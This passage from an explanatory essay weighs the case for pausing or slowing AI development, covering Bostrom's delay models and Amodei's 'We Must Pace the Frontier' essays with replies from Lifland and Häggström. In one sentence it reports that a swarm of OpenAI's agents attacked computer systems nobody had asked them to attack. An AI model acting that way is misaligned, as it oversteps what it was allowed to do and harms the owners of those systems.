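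Delaying would also give people time to improve things other than the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest having genetically engineered geniuses help. Governments could also learn to inspect AI companies and enforce agreements between countries, and the public could have a say in whether to take the risk.

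Cures for ageing would make waiting less harmful. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Most of them could then expect to survive a 50-year delay, and that delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay at today's death rates.

### Whether people would use the option

An option is valuable only if someone is still able and willing to use it. Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that a pause would go as planned. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another pause when one would help. Developers may move to countries with fewer rules, or governments may exempt military projects and continue them in secret. If researchers keep improving chips and algorithms during the pause, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends, giving people less time to adjust than if progress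 had been steady.

A pause could also last forever without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even if nobody procrastinates, the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with a personal interest in waiting another few decades. By the time they are old, a new group of middle-aged people will have replaced them.

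A permanent ban would be a serious loss mainly if it stayed in place after people learned to build an aligned AI. If steering never becomes possible, the ban only rules out an AI whose values are left to chance, and creating one may be worse than leaving humanity as it is.

How long people can wait also depends on who is waiting. A company that is ahead of its rivals can delay by using up its lead, and Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most. A government can enforce a longer pause on companies in its own country. An international agreement could make the pause longer still, though he thinks such a pause would be more likely to become permanent. If a rival will release an equally unsteerable AI in six months, a company that waits gains only what people can learn in those six months.

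### A request for an extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down. AIs had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

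When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he finds current models far more informative. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants developers to do with the time gained by slowing down, including aligning models with human values, studying what happens inside them, and testing them for longer.

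In his later models, Bostrom similarly expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down as they run out of easier problems. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once the system is finished. In some, people should even speed up beforehand so that this productive period starts sooner.

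Amodei's request is easy to justify if steering can improve. In the earlier example, a two-year delay at a hazard of 2.5% a year is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1.7% chance of making steering possible. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance only has to exceed about 0.07%. If steering can't improve and people learn nothing else, the delay brings no benefit, and the choice is again between creating the AI now and never creating it.

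In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully people train, test and govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So if he became convinced that AI was unsteerable, he would oppose ever building it, whereas someone who judged by life expectancy on Bostrom's simple model might favor building it now.

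Others doubt that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the United States isn't that far ahead of China, he thinks a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one.

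If Lifland is right, Binder's rule could mislead people who apply it one year at a time. Suppose the risk stays at 50% for ten years while researchers work on the basics, then drops to 5%. The rule would favour release in each of the first nine years because the risk isn't falling. But at a hazard of 2.5% a year, waiting the full ten years gives a 74% chance of success, compared with 50% for immediate release. People have to consider the whole path of safety research, and a long stretch without results doesn't prove that steering is impossible.

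In Dario Amodei's second essay, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that these waits would total only 84 days, even on the optimistic assumption that there will be six more generations of models once AI research becomes fully self-improving. He compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop, because slowing down a little won't keep the car from going over the edge.
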